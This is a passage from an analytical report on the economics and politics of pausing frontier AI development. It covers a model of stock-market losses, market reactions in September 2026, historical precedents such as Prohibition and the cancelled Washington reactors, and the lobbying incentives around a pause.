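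- Without a pause, the economy's annual growth rate would climb to 30% by 2040.
- Interest rates in 2029 are about 7% with a pause and 11% without one.
- Investors are mostly rational but briefly overreact, partly because some of them bought shares with borrowed money and have to sell when prices drop.

With these assumptions, the S&P 500 falls 27.8% at once. A year later it is still 17.6% below its starting level.

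| Group | Value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | $8 trillion | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Frontier labs | $3 trillion | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Companies outside AI | $35 trillion | −12.0% | −0.6% |
| Total | $72 trillion | −27.8% | −17.6% |

The labs lose the largest share of their value, but the hyperscalers lose the most money, $7.5 trillion of the $20 trillion total.

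Companies outside AI recover almost completely within a year, and lower interest rates probably help. An investor who wants an 11% return would pay $909 for a steady income of $100 a year, but one who accepts 7% would pay $1,429. The lower rates during a pause therefore make the profits of a supermarket or a railroad more valuable, which offsets some of the damage from slower growth.

McCluskey then changed his assumptions one at a time.

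| Assumption | Range he tried | Fall in the S&P 500 | Fall in hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to economic growth | Low to high | 22.5% to 31.8% | 26.8% to 40.4% |
| How far AI's near-term value depends on new training | Low to high | 22.2% to 31.2% | 26.3% to 38.9% |
| How fast computing power could grow | 40% to 80% a year | 24.1% to 30.8% | 29.0% to 38.4% |
| Regulation after the pause | Weak to aggressive | 24.5% to 30.3% | 29.5% to 37.7% |
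| Length of the pause | One to four years | 27.5% to 29.6% | 33.7% to 36.7% |
| How many tasks AI is about to master | Few to many | 27.1% to 28.4% | 33.2% to 34.9% |

The first two matter most. The S&P 500 fell 18.9% when he set both low and 35.9% when he set both high. Hyperscalers lost at least a quarter of their value in every case he lists for them.

### Why the length hardly matters

A one-year pause costs shareholders nearly as much as a four-year pause in this model. McCluskey's revenue forecasts for the AI industry show why.

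| Year | Revenue without a pause | Growth | Revenue with a pause | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $0.93 trillion | 63% | $0.93 trillion | 63% |
| 2028 | $1.52 trillion | 63% | $0.91 trillion | −2% |
| 2029 | $2.43 trillion | 60.5% | $1.22 trillion | 33.4% |
| 2030 | $3.84 trillion | 58% | $1.67 trillion | 37.7% |
| 2035 | $32.4 trillion | 50% | $7.4 trillion | 32.5% |
| 2040 | $200.6 trillion | 40% | $26.0 trillion | 26% |

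Most of the shock comes in 2028, the first year of the pause, when revenue shrinks by 2% instead of growing by 63%. Even a one-year pause would include that year. In 2029, the second year, revenue is already growing by a third.

Regulation continues after the pause ends, so growth from 2030 on is about 65% of the unregulated rate every year. If the pause ended a year early and the same 65% applied to 2029, revenue would grow by about 39% that year instead of 33%, and all later revenue would be only about 4% higher.

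Investors in this model also care far more about the distant future than about the pause. Before discounting, 88% of the revenue lost by 2040 is lost in the last five years, and less than 0.5% is lost in 2028 and 2029. Share prices fall as soon as investors expect these revenue losses, so investors can't avoid the fall by waiting out the pause.

If the model is right, shareholders would have nearly as much reason to fight a short pause as a long one. But that depends heavily on their expecting strict regulation afterward. If AI revenue instead returned to its unregulated growth rates in 2030, it would reach about $101 trillion in 2040, nearly four times the model's figure. Even McCluskey's mildest case has progress at only 75% of the unregulated rate, so he does not show what a pause followed by a full restart would cost.

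### Weak points in the model

The 30% growth rate is the boldest assumption. An economy growing that fast doubles in about two years and eight months, while the US economy grew 2.2% in 2025. The AI industry's revenue in 2040 would be more than six times today's US GDP. McCluskey defends the figure mainly as a forecast of what investors will believe in 2028, which is the relevant question for estimating share prices. He also thinks growth could be even higher.

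If investors come to expect such growth, though, they should already have bid up shares before the pause. McCluskey's starting market of $72 trillion is only slightly larger than the S&P 500 was in the summer of 2026, at about $68 trillion. A market that rose by 39% and then fell by 27.8% would end up where it started. Shareholders would still be angry, but the savings they have today would be intact. If investors never expect such growth, they have less to lose from a pause.

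The model's "implied AI sector market cap loss" of $839.51 trillion can't be right, because the four groups of AI companies are worth $37 trillion together and shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. The figure is almost exactly 7.5 times the present value of the lost AI revenue, which is $111.93 trillion. A present value already adds up many years of sales, so multiplying it, as investors sometimes do with a single year's sales to value a company, appears to count future sales twice.

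The sector losses in the first table are more reasonable. AI companies lose a combined $15.8 trillion, or 14% of the present value of the lost revenue. That would be about right if they had expected 14 cents of profit from each dollar of sales. But the model must use some other step to convert lost revenue into share prices, and reporting 27.8% to one decimal place implies more precision than such a step can give.

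McCluskey's market also has different sector weights from the actual S&P 500. Hyperscalers make up 31% of his market and chipmakers 11%, while the four largest cloud spenders make up about 17% of the S&P 500 and chipmakers 19%. If the S&P 500's sectors suffered the losses McCluskey assigns them, including 12% for all other companies, the index would fall by about 24%. Chipmakers would be the largest source of that loss.

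One reader replied that McCluskey's post seemed to confuse the market with the economy. The reader argued that growth investors who sold AI shares would quickly buy whatever looked next most promising, while workers and physical investment would take longer to move. In the reader's view, the lasting economic effect would come mostly through productivity.

The objection limits what can be concluded from an estimate of share prices, but doesn't refute the estimate itself. By the usual estimate of the wealth effect, a 27.8% fall in share prices would cut American households' spending by about $220 billion a year, or 0.7% of GDP. After the partial recovery, the cut would be about $140 billion a year.

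The reader's point about money moving also casts doubt on the immediate 12% fall for companies outside AI. *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a standard measure of chip shares, fell 12% in two sessions in early July while the Dow Jones Industrial Average hit a record. Investors were moving from chips into software. A government-imposed pause would frighten them more, but they would still have to put their money somewhere.

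### September 14, 2026

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on a Saturday, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him before markets opened on Monday. Roytburg (2026) recorded that morning's prices in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. The closing prices come from 金融界's *费城半导体一夜暴跌近6%，AI“减速”吓崩了谁？* (2026), a report published on a Chinese financial site.

| Share or index | Monday morning | Close |
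|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | Almost −6% | −5.86% |
| Nvidia | More than −3% | −3.36% |
| Amazon | About −1.6% | −1.26% |
| Microsoft | +1.6% | +1.97% |
| Meta | About +1.4% | +2.71% |
| Alphabet | Almost +2% | +3.06% |

Every stock in the chip index fell, and many fell much further than Nvidia. Teradyne, which makes chip-testing equipment, lost 13.3%. ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials, which make machines for chip factories, each lost more than 7%.

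The equipment makers depend on growth even more than Nvidia does. A factory with 100 machines might buy 10 a year to replace old ones and 20 to expand. If orders for its chips merely stop growing, it sells as many chips as before but buys 10 machines instead of 30. That may be why the equipment makers did so badly, though Skyworks, which mostly makes chips for phones, also lost more than 10%.

The wider S&P 500 fell only 0.48%, and more of its shares rose than fell (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*). Chipmakers alone should have taken about one percentage point off the index, so its other shares must have risen slightly overall.

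Some of the largest gains were in software. Intuit rose 5.5%, Adobe 5.3% and Autodesk 7.8%. Shares in several software companies had fallen sharply earlier because investors feared that AI products would undercut them, and slower progress in frontier AI would give these companies more time to adapt.

Losses were heavier abroad. Sunil (2026), in *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*, reports that SK Hynix closed more than 6% lower and Samsung more than 4% lower, and that South Korea's main index lost 3.3%. In Tokyo, SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7%. SoftBank had a separate reason to fall, because Altman had also said that weekend that OpenAI would probably not go public until 2027.

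### Other news that day

Investors also had worries besides AI. Oil briefly approached $110 a barrel after an attack on a Saudi pipeline, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5% for the first time in nearly three years. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) put the odds of a Federal Reserve rate rise that Wednesday at 88%, based on market prices. Higher interest rates reduce what investors will pay for profits far in the future, which hurts the share prices of fast-growing companies most.

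All of this could have made the fall in chip shares worse, but it doesn't easily explain why Alphabet rose, and rising interest rates would normally hurt software shares too. The gap between the groups is therefore better evidence about a slowdown than the size of any one fall.

A drop of nearly 6% in chip shares is also less unusual than it sounds. The chip index lost 15.7% over eight sessions in October (EconoTimes, *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close*, 2026). *PHLX Semiconductor Index Gains 1.61% After Weekly Loss Exceeded 11%* (EconoTimes, 2026) linked the worst week of that slide to the cost of financing AI. On October 30 the index was down more than 7% by late morning, with Intel down 28% (EconoTimes, *Intel Leads Semiconductor Selloff as Philadelphia Index Falls More Than 7%*, 2026). The index fell 6.4% on December 4, one day after passing 10,000 (Ehsan,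 *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*, 2026).

The September reaction was brief. Chip shares were recovering by Tuesday morning, when AMD was up 3.48% (International Business Times, *AMD Shares Rebound 3.48% as Chip Stocks Recover*, 2026). The Dow lost 328 points that day, but *Dow Loses 328 Points While Waiting for the Fed* (Dittman, 2026) attributed this to oil, bond yields and the Fed meeting. By September 23 the S&P 500 was about 1% above its September 14 close.

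That same day, Alphabet fell 4%, Meta rose a little and Microsoft was flat (Moadel, 2026, *Alphabet Drops 4%, Meta Edges Higher as AI Rotation Splits Big Tech*). The cloud companies' shares often move differently for company-specific reasons, so one Monday's prices are weak evidence of a broader pattern.

By December 4 the S&P 500 was about 4% below its September 14 close, and the chip index was more than a quarter below its October 6 level. Chip shareholders therefore lost far more during the autumn, when there was no slowdown, than on the day the industry's leaders asked for one.

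### Why the cloud companies might gain

Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, gave Roytburg this explanation for the split. If AI keeps improving exponentially, Microsoft, Amazon and Google have to keep building data centers. If progress slows, they can "just digest what they have". Their revenue could keep rising while their spending fell, leaving them with much more cash. Amazon similarly built fewer warehouses after the pandemic and kept using the ones it had, and its cash flow surged.

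The contest model of data-center spending gives the same result, since every company gains if all of them cut back together. Investors had also shown they disliked the spending. On June 22, BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported that shares had fallen 6% for Alphabet, 4.8% for Amazon, and around 3% for Meta and Microsoft. A fund manager blamed continuing anxiety about the companies' AI spending, though Alphabet had also just lost a Nobel laureate to Anthropic.

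Amazon doesn't fit Luria's account well. Amazon plans to spend more than any of the other three, and its free cash flow is deeply negative, so it should have gained the most from a chance to stop. Expensive fuel may have worried its investors because it delivers parcels, but this is a guess. The hyperscalers also can't stop as quickly as Luria suggests, because they have already committed so much of their future spending to suppliers.

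Dan Ives, a technology analyst, doubted that spending was in danger. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slow down, software companies, Meta and other model developers can use the time to catch up. China isn't slowing, and Z.AI, one of its leading labs, had raised another $5 billion that weekend.

Meta's rise fits both explanations, because Meta could either save money or catch up. Luria and Ives disagree about Nvidia. If Luria is right, Nvidia would lose many of its orders in a real slowdown, but if Ives is right, other buyers would replace much of what the leading labs no longer needed. Ives's argument holds only if the slowdown doesn't bind those other buyers, because an agreement that also covered Meta and the Chinese labs would take away their chance to catch up.

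### Reconciling the model with the market

Many investors doubted that a slowdown would happen. Luria said the labs had not announced a halt to training, and "until they say that, they're not actually slowing down". President Trump wrote on the Monday that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Shareholders who expected no government action had little reason to sell all their shares.

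Doubt that a pause will happen can explain why share prices moved so little, but not why hyperscalers rose. Suppose investors fully believed McCluskey's estimates of how much each sector would lose in a pause, and the weekend's news only made that pause more likely. Chip shares fell by 5.86%, about a tenth of the 56.2% loss he estimated for them, so the chance of a pause would have risen by about ten percentage points. Every other group should then also have moved by about a tenth of his estimate for that group.

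| Group | Fall in McCluskey's model | A tenth of that, to match chips | Actual close on September 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | −56.2% | −5.9% | −5.9% |
| Hyperscalers | −34.1% | −3.6% | +1.6% (simple average of four) |
| S&P 500 | −27.8% | −2.9% | −0.5% |

Investors would have had to be thinking of a milder slowdown than McCluskey's, or expecting less from AI than he assumes they will in 2028, and both are likely. Amodei's proposal was far milder than a 90% cut in training spending.

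An invented example shows why expectations matter. A cloud company takes in $100 billion of cash a year from its operations, spends $90 billion of it on data centers and keeps $10 billion. Under a slowdown, it would spend only $30 billion a year, to replace old equipment, and keep $70 billion. An investor who wants a 7% return would value that yearly $70 billion at $1 trillion. Without a slowdown, the company would keep $10 billion a year for five years, then a larger sum each year once the new data centers pay off.

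| Expected yearly cash from year six, without a slowdown | Company's value without a slowdown | Effect of a slowdown on its value |
|---|---|---|
| $80 billion | $856 billion | +17% |
| $94 billion | $1,000 billion | None |
| $145 billion | $1,518 billion | −34% |

The same slowdown raises the company's value if investors expect a modest payoff and cuts it by a third if they expect a large one. In September, shareholders seem to have expected a payoff near the modest end, at the top of the table. McCluskey thinks that by 2028 AI's abilities will have surprised them and they will expect the large payoff at the bottom. If he is right, hyperscalers that would gain from a slowdown today could lose heavily from the same one two years later.

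His published results start from lost revenue and show no separate gain from lower data-center spending. Adding that gain would not change his answer much. If the four companies halved their 2026 capital spending, they would save about $365 billion a year, so they would need about 20 years to save the $7.5 trillion that hyperscalers lose in his model.

### Which companies would win or lose

Which stocks would lose value depends on the type of slowdown. 金融界 distinguishes between a delay in releasing models, slower expansion of training, and a cut in data-center spending.

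A delay in releases would mainly hurt labs and the companies that sell products built on the labs' newest models. Nvidia would lose little, because the labs would already have used most of the chips they needed for training, and longer safety tests would use more. Software companies that fear competition from AI would gain some time, and so would labs that are behind.

Slower training might reduce chip orders, but a lab could train less often and use more chips each time. Four training runs a year on 100,000 chips each use about as much computing as two runs of the same length on 200,000. If total training did fall, the makers of AI processors and fast memory would suffer first, along with companies like Coherent, whose optical parts connect chips in very large clusters and whose shares fell 12.7% on September 14. Growing demand for inference would make up for some of these companies' losses.

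A cut in data-center spending would hurt nearly every hardware supplier. Makers of transformers and gas turbines would probably be hurt last, since customers order their products years ahead, but shares in Siemens Energy still fell on Monday, September 14. Alphabet and Meta could keep earning money from their large advertising businesses while they spent less. Neoclouds have no such business, and their shares fell the same day, along with chipmakers' shares.

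## How AI's economic size compares with technologies restricted in the past

A strict pause could cost shareholders trillions of dollars, and whether any government has ever restricted something so valuable depends on how value is measured. Relative to the US economy, OpenAI and Anthropic together earn less than the federal government alone collected from alcohol in 1919, just before Prohibition. Annual spending on data centers is much larger, and few past restrictions affected anything of comparable size.

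### Sales, capital and captured value

Annual sales show how much income a restriction can put at risk. Invested capital, the money already in plants and equipment, shows how much property could lose its value. Both need adjusting for the size of the economy when the restriction began. The US government collected $482 million from alcohol in 1919, which was about 0.6% of GDP. The same share of today's GDP would be almost $190 billion.

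A technology's benefit to society can be far greater than its sales. Its owners receive only part of that benefit as income, called the captured value, and only that part gives them a financial reason to fight a restriction. In a hypothetical example, a company expects to sell $30 billion of a vaccine, and approval a month earlier would save society $500 billion. If the company sells the same doses at the same price either way, it gains only a month's interest on $30 billion, which at 5% a year is about $125 million, or 1/4,000 of society's gain.

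### Three technologies that nobody pushed through

The research group AI Impacts has looked for technologies that people held back from despite a strong incentive to pursue them. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials.

Geoengineering here means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. No country has done it. Scientists published little on the subject before 2006, and environmental groups helped stop both outdoor experiments researchers had attempted since 2010. Resistance may be weakening, since Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) notes that people increasingly present it as an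 emergency remedy.

In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023), Heninger estimated what the United States loses by making new reactors too expensive to build. He supposed that cheap reactors, instead of coal, generated a fifth of the country's electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year. At $20 per megawatt-hour, the saving would be $16 billion a year, or 4% of what Americans spend on electricity. If the reactors replaced natural gas, the direct saving would be close to zero.

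In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study that estimated Covid-19 vaccines would have been licensed one to eight months sooner with such trials. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives the value lost.

| Technology | Estimated benefit to society | What a well-placed actor might have captured |
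|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | About $10 billion a year for a large country |
| Cheap US nuclear power in place of coal | $16 billion a year in electricity costs, $30 billion in climate damage and up to 20,000 lives | Some of the $16 billion |
| Challenge trials for Covid-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion in total and 100,000 to 1 million lives | Unclear, perhaps very little |

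The group's main doubt is about the gap between the last two columns. Rick Korzekwa, summarizing the project in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), wrote that it isn't clear whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. A coastal city could protect itself for less by building levees than by cooling the planet. Oil companies might protect their market with geoengineering, but the net gain looks marginal. Many of the benefits of replacing coal with nuclear power go to people who breathe cleaner air but don't pay the reactor's owner for it.

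Korzekwa valued the restricted technologies he studied at hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars and compared this with annual AI funding of about $100 billion, which made AI look less economically tempting. AI spending has since outgrown the funding figure he used. Four cloud companies alone now plan about seven times that amount in annual capital spending.

The comparison was also uneven from the start, because it set benefits to society against investors' spending. Geoengineering would cost at most a tenth of what investors put into AI in 2023, and even the whole $16 billion from cheap nuclear power is less than Anthropic now takes in every quarter. Korzekwa expected AI's value to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and the labs' revenue since then suggests he was right. His cases are good evidence that scientific opinion and social norms can hold back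 a useful technology, but only weak evidence that norms can restrain companies already making this much money from one.

### Industries that were already selling

Governments have also restricted products that were already selling in large quantities. Tax receipts give a minimum size for the American alcohol market. Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, a reprint of a 2006 article by the historian J. S. Blocker, gives 1919 receipts of $365 million from spirits and $117 million from beer and other fermented drinks.

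The United States began to phase lead out of gasoline in 1973, when drivers bought a little over 100 billion gallons, most of it leaded, at about 39 cents each. In 1987 governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. DuPont, the largest maker, sold roughly $600 million of them a year, and an industry group estimated that $28 billion of American goods and services relied on them. By 1989 American manufacturers used only about 55,000 tonnes of raw asbestos a year. The Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products that year, but a court overturned most of the ban two years later.

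| Industry | Year | What the figure counts | Amount | Share of US GDP that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 1919 | Federal taxes only | $0.48 billion | 0.6% |
| Leaded gasoline | 1973 | All gasoline sales, mostly leaded | About $40 billion | 2.8% |
| CFCs | 1987 | DuPont's sales | About $0.6 billion | 0.01% |
| Products relying on CFCs | 1987 | Sales, industry estimate | $28 billion | 0.6% |
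| Asbestos | 1989 | Raw fiber | Well under $0.1 billion | Under 0.002% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 2026 | Revenue at the third-quarter rate | $108 billion | 0.35% |
| Four largest cloud spenders | 2026 | Planned capital spending | $720–740 billion | 2.4% |

These figures count different things, so comparisons between them are rough. The gasoline figure is the largest, but it is a poor measure of what oil companies stood to lose, because they went on selling gasoline without the lead. Refrigerator makers likewise switched to other chemicals.

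Alcohol is the closest precedent for a ban on a whole product, because brewers and distillers had no legal substitute that sold nearly as well. If taxes made up a quarter of what drinkers spent, alcohol sales came to about 2.4% of GDP, the same share that the four cloud companies now spend on long-lived assets. So it isn't safe to assume that AI is larger than anything a democracy has banned.

### The reactors that Washington State abandoned

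None of these figures measures the capital invested in a restricted industry. Of the restricted industries, nuclear power comes closest to AI in invested capital. Utilities had to spend heavily on a reactor for years, mostly with borrowed money, before they could sell any electricity from it.

By 1974 the Washington Public Power Supply System, an agency that served public utilities in the Pacific Northwest, had set out to build five reactors. Their expected total cost rose from $7 billion in the mid-1970s to $24 billion in 1982, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983). The $24 billion equaled about 0.7% of one year's US GDP and was to be spent over more than a decade. The four cloud companies plan to spend more than three times that share of GDP in 2026.

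For reactors 4 and 5, 88 utilities signed take-or-pay contracts, which obliged them to pay even if the reactors never ran. The agency borrowed against those promises, and it also borrowed to pay the interest. SEC (1988), a staff report by the US securities regulator, describes how the plan failed:

1. The agency sold its first long-term bonds for the two reactors in February 1977. Its original estimate of their total cost was $2.25 billion.
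2. From 1979 inflation and rising interest rates made the bonds harder to sell. From early 1980 the agency received only one bid at each sale.
3. By March 1981 the agency had borrowed $2.25 billion, the whole of the original estimate. Reactor 4 was 16% complete and reactor 5 was 11% complete.
4. In May 1981 a new budget put the cost at almost $12 billion. The banks selling the bonds would go on only if the utilities started paying half the interest, and the utilities did not agree to it.
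5. The agency cancelled both reactors in January 1982.
6. In June 1983 the state's supreme court ruled that many of the utilities had never had the authority to sign the contracts. The agency then defaulted on all $2.25 billion, the largest municipal bond default in US history up to that time.

The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS* reports that the bondholders eventually recovered about 10 cents on the dollar. Investors in reactors 1, 2 and 3 did much better because the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency, had in effect promised to repay their bonds, which totaled about $6.2 billion. Only one of those three reactors opened, but Bonneville kept paying. According to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, the region's electricity customers will be paying for unfinished reactors until 2044.

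Neither group of lenders got the abandoned reactors finished. Once construction stopped, the bank representing the holders of the defaulted bonds went to court to make the utilities pay. *Nuclear plant cancellations*, an article in the journal *Energy*, found that electricity customers and taxpayers bore most of the losses nationwide. People who have already put money into a data center might likewise fight more for compensation than to keep building. Take-or-pay contracts, which Alphabet and others have also signed, protect lenders only if the customer can pay and a court will enforce the contract.

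### Regulation, weak demand and high interest rates

No law banned the Washington reactors, so they are an example of restriction overcoming financial investment only to the extent that regulation caused the collapse.

Heninger mainly blames regulation for the cost of American reactors. Those begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. He considers rule changes during construction especially damaging. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (2026) also treats the rising costs as a policy choice, because some other countries avoided them.

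But many utilities had pulled back before the worst of this. In the second half of 1974 they deferred about half of all nuclear projects, citing worsening finances and lower demand forecasts (official account quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*). The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which turned many Americans against nuclear power, came almost five years later.

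Utilities in the Northwest had expected electricity use to grow by 7% a year during the 1970s, or 97% over the decade. It grew by 4% a year, or 48% over the decade, so the region needed only about half the extra power they had planned for. By 1983 the forecast for the rest of the century was 2% a year. The reactors were partly responsible for the slower growth, because utilities passed the cost of the reactors on to customers, who then used less electricity. The average retail price rose from 1.7 to 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour between 1979 and 1983.

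The effect of interest rates is harder to separate from that of regulation, because a delay costs more when rates are high. Suppose a utility borrows $4 billion in equal yearly amounts to build a reactor, and pays no interest until the reactor opens.

| Construction time | Interest rate | Interest owed at opening |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 6% | $0.65 billion |
| 12 years | 6% | $1.62 billion |
| 6 years | 12% | $1.41 billion |
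| 12 years | 12% | $4.04 billion |

Doubling the construction time adds about $1.0 billion of interest, and doubling the interest rate adds about $0.8 billion. Doubling both adds $3.4 billion. Nearly half of that extra cost comes from the combination, so nobody can attribute that part to regulators or lenders alone.

Weak demand and the cost of borrowing would probably have been enough to stop reactors 4 and 5. Regulation also raised costs, but the evidence doesn't show by how much. AI companies today have customers who want more computing power than they can get. A limit on AI imposed now would have to slow the industry without the weak demand and expensive credit that also held back nuclear power.

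The owners of finished reactors kept their income. GAO, the congressional auditor, reported in 1989 that the United States had 110 licensed reactors at the end of 1988, producing about 20% of its electricity. But OTA, a research office that served Congress, had written in 1984 that no electric utility would seriously consider ordering a new one. Nuclear power therefore stopped growing without anyone having to shut down the existing business. A limit on AI training would similarly leave today's models running.

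Korzekwa adds that such a stop can last because it keeps builders from learning to make the technology more cheaply, as they usually do when they make more of it. When utilities stopped building reactors, reactors stayed expensive and fewer people wanted them. He is very unsure whether this would happen with AI, because labs might be able to develop dangerous systems without selling them widely.

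### Liquor taxes and the repeal of Prohibition

Prohibition, unlike the decline of nuclear power, was a deliberate ban on a profitable industry. The United States had 1,300 breweries producing full-strength beer in 1916 and none a decade later. Over roughly the same period, the number of distilleries fell by 85% and liquor wholesalers by 96%. The alliance between brewers and distillers had broken down before the ban, and many brewers had expected moderate-strength beer to remain legal.

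The government also gave up a great deal of tax revenue. Boudreaux and Pritchard, in *The Price of Prohibition* (1994), argue that revenue explains both when Congress adopted the ban and when it dropped it. Liquor taxes had supplied about a third of federal revenue for several decades before the First World War. Revenue from the new income tax then grew from $125 million in 1916 to $2.3 billion in 1918. In October 1917, Congress approved the law that produced most of that increase. Two months later, when it could afford to do without liquor taxes, it voted for the Prohibition amendment.

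During the Depression, US income tax receipts fell 60% between 1930 and 1933, after adjusting for prices. Congress proposed the amendment that ended Prohibition in February 1933. A House leader who had fought for repeal said in 1934 that it would have taken at least another ten years without the argument that it would raise tax revenue.

The size of the shortfall is a rough test of this explanation. Total federal receipts fell from $4.06 billion in 1930 to $2.57 billion in 1933, a gap of about $1.5 billion. Matching the alcohol revenue of 1919, when prices were similar, would have filled about a third of that gap. A prominent campaigner for repeal promised at least $1 billion a year, which would have filled two thirds. Liquor taxes rose from 2% of federal revenue in 1933 to 13% in 1936. The revenue was large enough to appeal to a Congress desperate for money, but too small to replace the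 lost income tax.

Other explanations fit the same dates, and Boudreaux and Pritchard themselves say that taxes were not the only factor. Blocker agrees that the Depression made repeal possible, but he gives weight to jobs as well as taxes, since voters hoped reopened breweries would hire people. Prohibition's supporters had also promised prosperity, and they lost credibility when the economy collapsed.

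Their argument also has a gap. They reason that Congress could have satisfied drinkers by not enforcing the ban, but had to repeal the amendment to collect taxes. In March 1933, however, Congress legalized and taxed weak beer by declaring it non-intoxicating, months before the states completed repeal. It could perhaps have raised a good part of the money that way and kept the ban on spirits. Blocker likewise thinks a milder form of Prohibition might have addressed the economic concerns. Lost revenue therefore explains the timing of repeal better than it explains why Congress sought full repeal.

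The campaign against Prohibition in the 1920s suggests that money alone does not decide fights over bans. The leading repeal organization was well funded and drew its support mainly from conservative businessmen, but voters ignored it. In 1928, eight years into the ban, they elected Herbert Hoover, who supported Prohibition, over an opponent who wanted to end it. Repeal came only after the economy had collapsed and millions of other people had their own reasons to want it. By then the ban had lasted almost 14 years, longer than most proposals for slowing AI would need.

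### The market losses of spring 2020

Prohibition took away one industry's business, but in early 2020 governments restricted much of the economy at once. Shareholders' losses had already exceeded the 27.8% that Peter McCluskey's model predicts for a two-year AI pause. The S&P 500 fell 34% between February 19 and March 23, a loss of roughly $9.5 trillion.

Stay-at-home orders did not cause most of that fall. California issued the first statewide order on March 19, when the index was already down 29%. Share prices reached their lowest point four days later, then rose for weeks while most of the country was under similar orders. People had also begun staying home on their own. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared neighboring areas with different rules in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020) and found that visits to businesses fell by 60 percentage points, of which legal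 restrictions accounted for only 7.

Governors were still willing to close businesses in the middle of the 2020 stock market crash, when they could not know that shares would recover. US output was about 8% lower in the second quarter of that year than in the first. Lobbies with a stake in open shops or rising share prices did not prevent the closures, at least for a while.

The COVID-19 shutdowns were short, and many US states began lifting their stay-at-home orders within five to ten weeks. Share prices had passed their February 2020 record by August, whereas McCluskey expects the S&P 500 to be 17.6% down a year after a pause begins. Governments also paid many of those who lost income. Congress approved about $2.2 trillion of relief in March, and on the day share prices hit bottom, the Federal Reserve announced it would support corporate bonds. An AI slowdown that cost investors a similar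 amount, without compensation or a quick recovery, would be harder to sustain.

Some narrower restrictions lasted much longer. The United States barred most travelers from Europe for about 20 months, despite heavy losses for airlines. China kept its strict controls for almost three years, though its government faced no elections. A limit on training resembles the travel ban more than the stay-at-home orders, because it would hurt a few companies badly without changing most people's daily lives. But deaths from Covid-19 appeared in the news every day, and most of the harm a slowdown is meant to prevent hasn't happened.

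### How the cases were chosen

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* describes how researchers brainstormed, asked other people and searched for examples of resisted technologies, then chose a promising one to study. This method finds successes and leaves out failed attempts to restrict valuable technologies. It could have produced the same list whether three attempts out of three had succeeded or three out of 300. Prohibition and the Washington default are no more typical, since they are famous partly because they were so unusual.

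A few past cases can still disprove a sweeping claim, as Prohibition in the United States, which began in 1920, does for the claim that a democracy can't close a large and profitable industry. But they can't show how likely a limit on AI is to pass or survive. To estimate that, researchers would need a list of attempted restrictions, including those that failed, with the income at stake in each. AI Impacts has a longer list of candidates it has not investigated, including CFCs, genetically modified crops and fracking.

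A restriction that counts as a success in these studies might also be inadequate for AI. Italy closed its last reactors by 1990, while France went on to get 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. The closures still reduced Italy's risk of an accident at home. Korzekwa points out that the danger from reactors grows roughly with their number, but a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, one country that kept building it could put all the others at risk even if they had stopped.

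## How economic interests shape the politics of a slowdown

A financial loss doesn't change the law by itself. Well-funded opponents of Prohibition, for example, failed for years to get it repealed. The usual explanation of how losses can lead to legal change comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake.

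Suppose a limit on AI would cost each of ten companies $1 billion a year and would be worth $100 a year to each of 130 million households. The households would gain $13 billion and the companies would lose $10 billion, so the limit is worth having. But a company that could reduce the limit's chance of passing by ten percentage points would save an average of $100 million a year, so it has good reason to spend heavily on lobbying. The same reduction would cost each household an average of $10 a year, and a single household has little influence over whether the limit passes.

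Olson's account fits chipmakers well, because there are few of them and they would lose orders. It fits the labs less well, since a limit that binds all of them might leave some better off. It also fits people who oppose a data center planned next to their homes, a small group with a lot at stake that has organized very effectively.

### Campaign money in 2026

American super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. Most of the money came from two networks that disagree with each other:

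- Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million.
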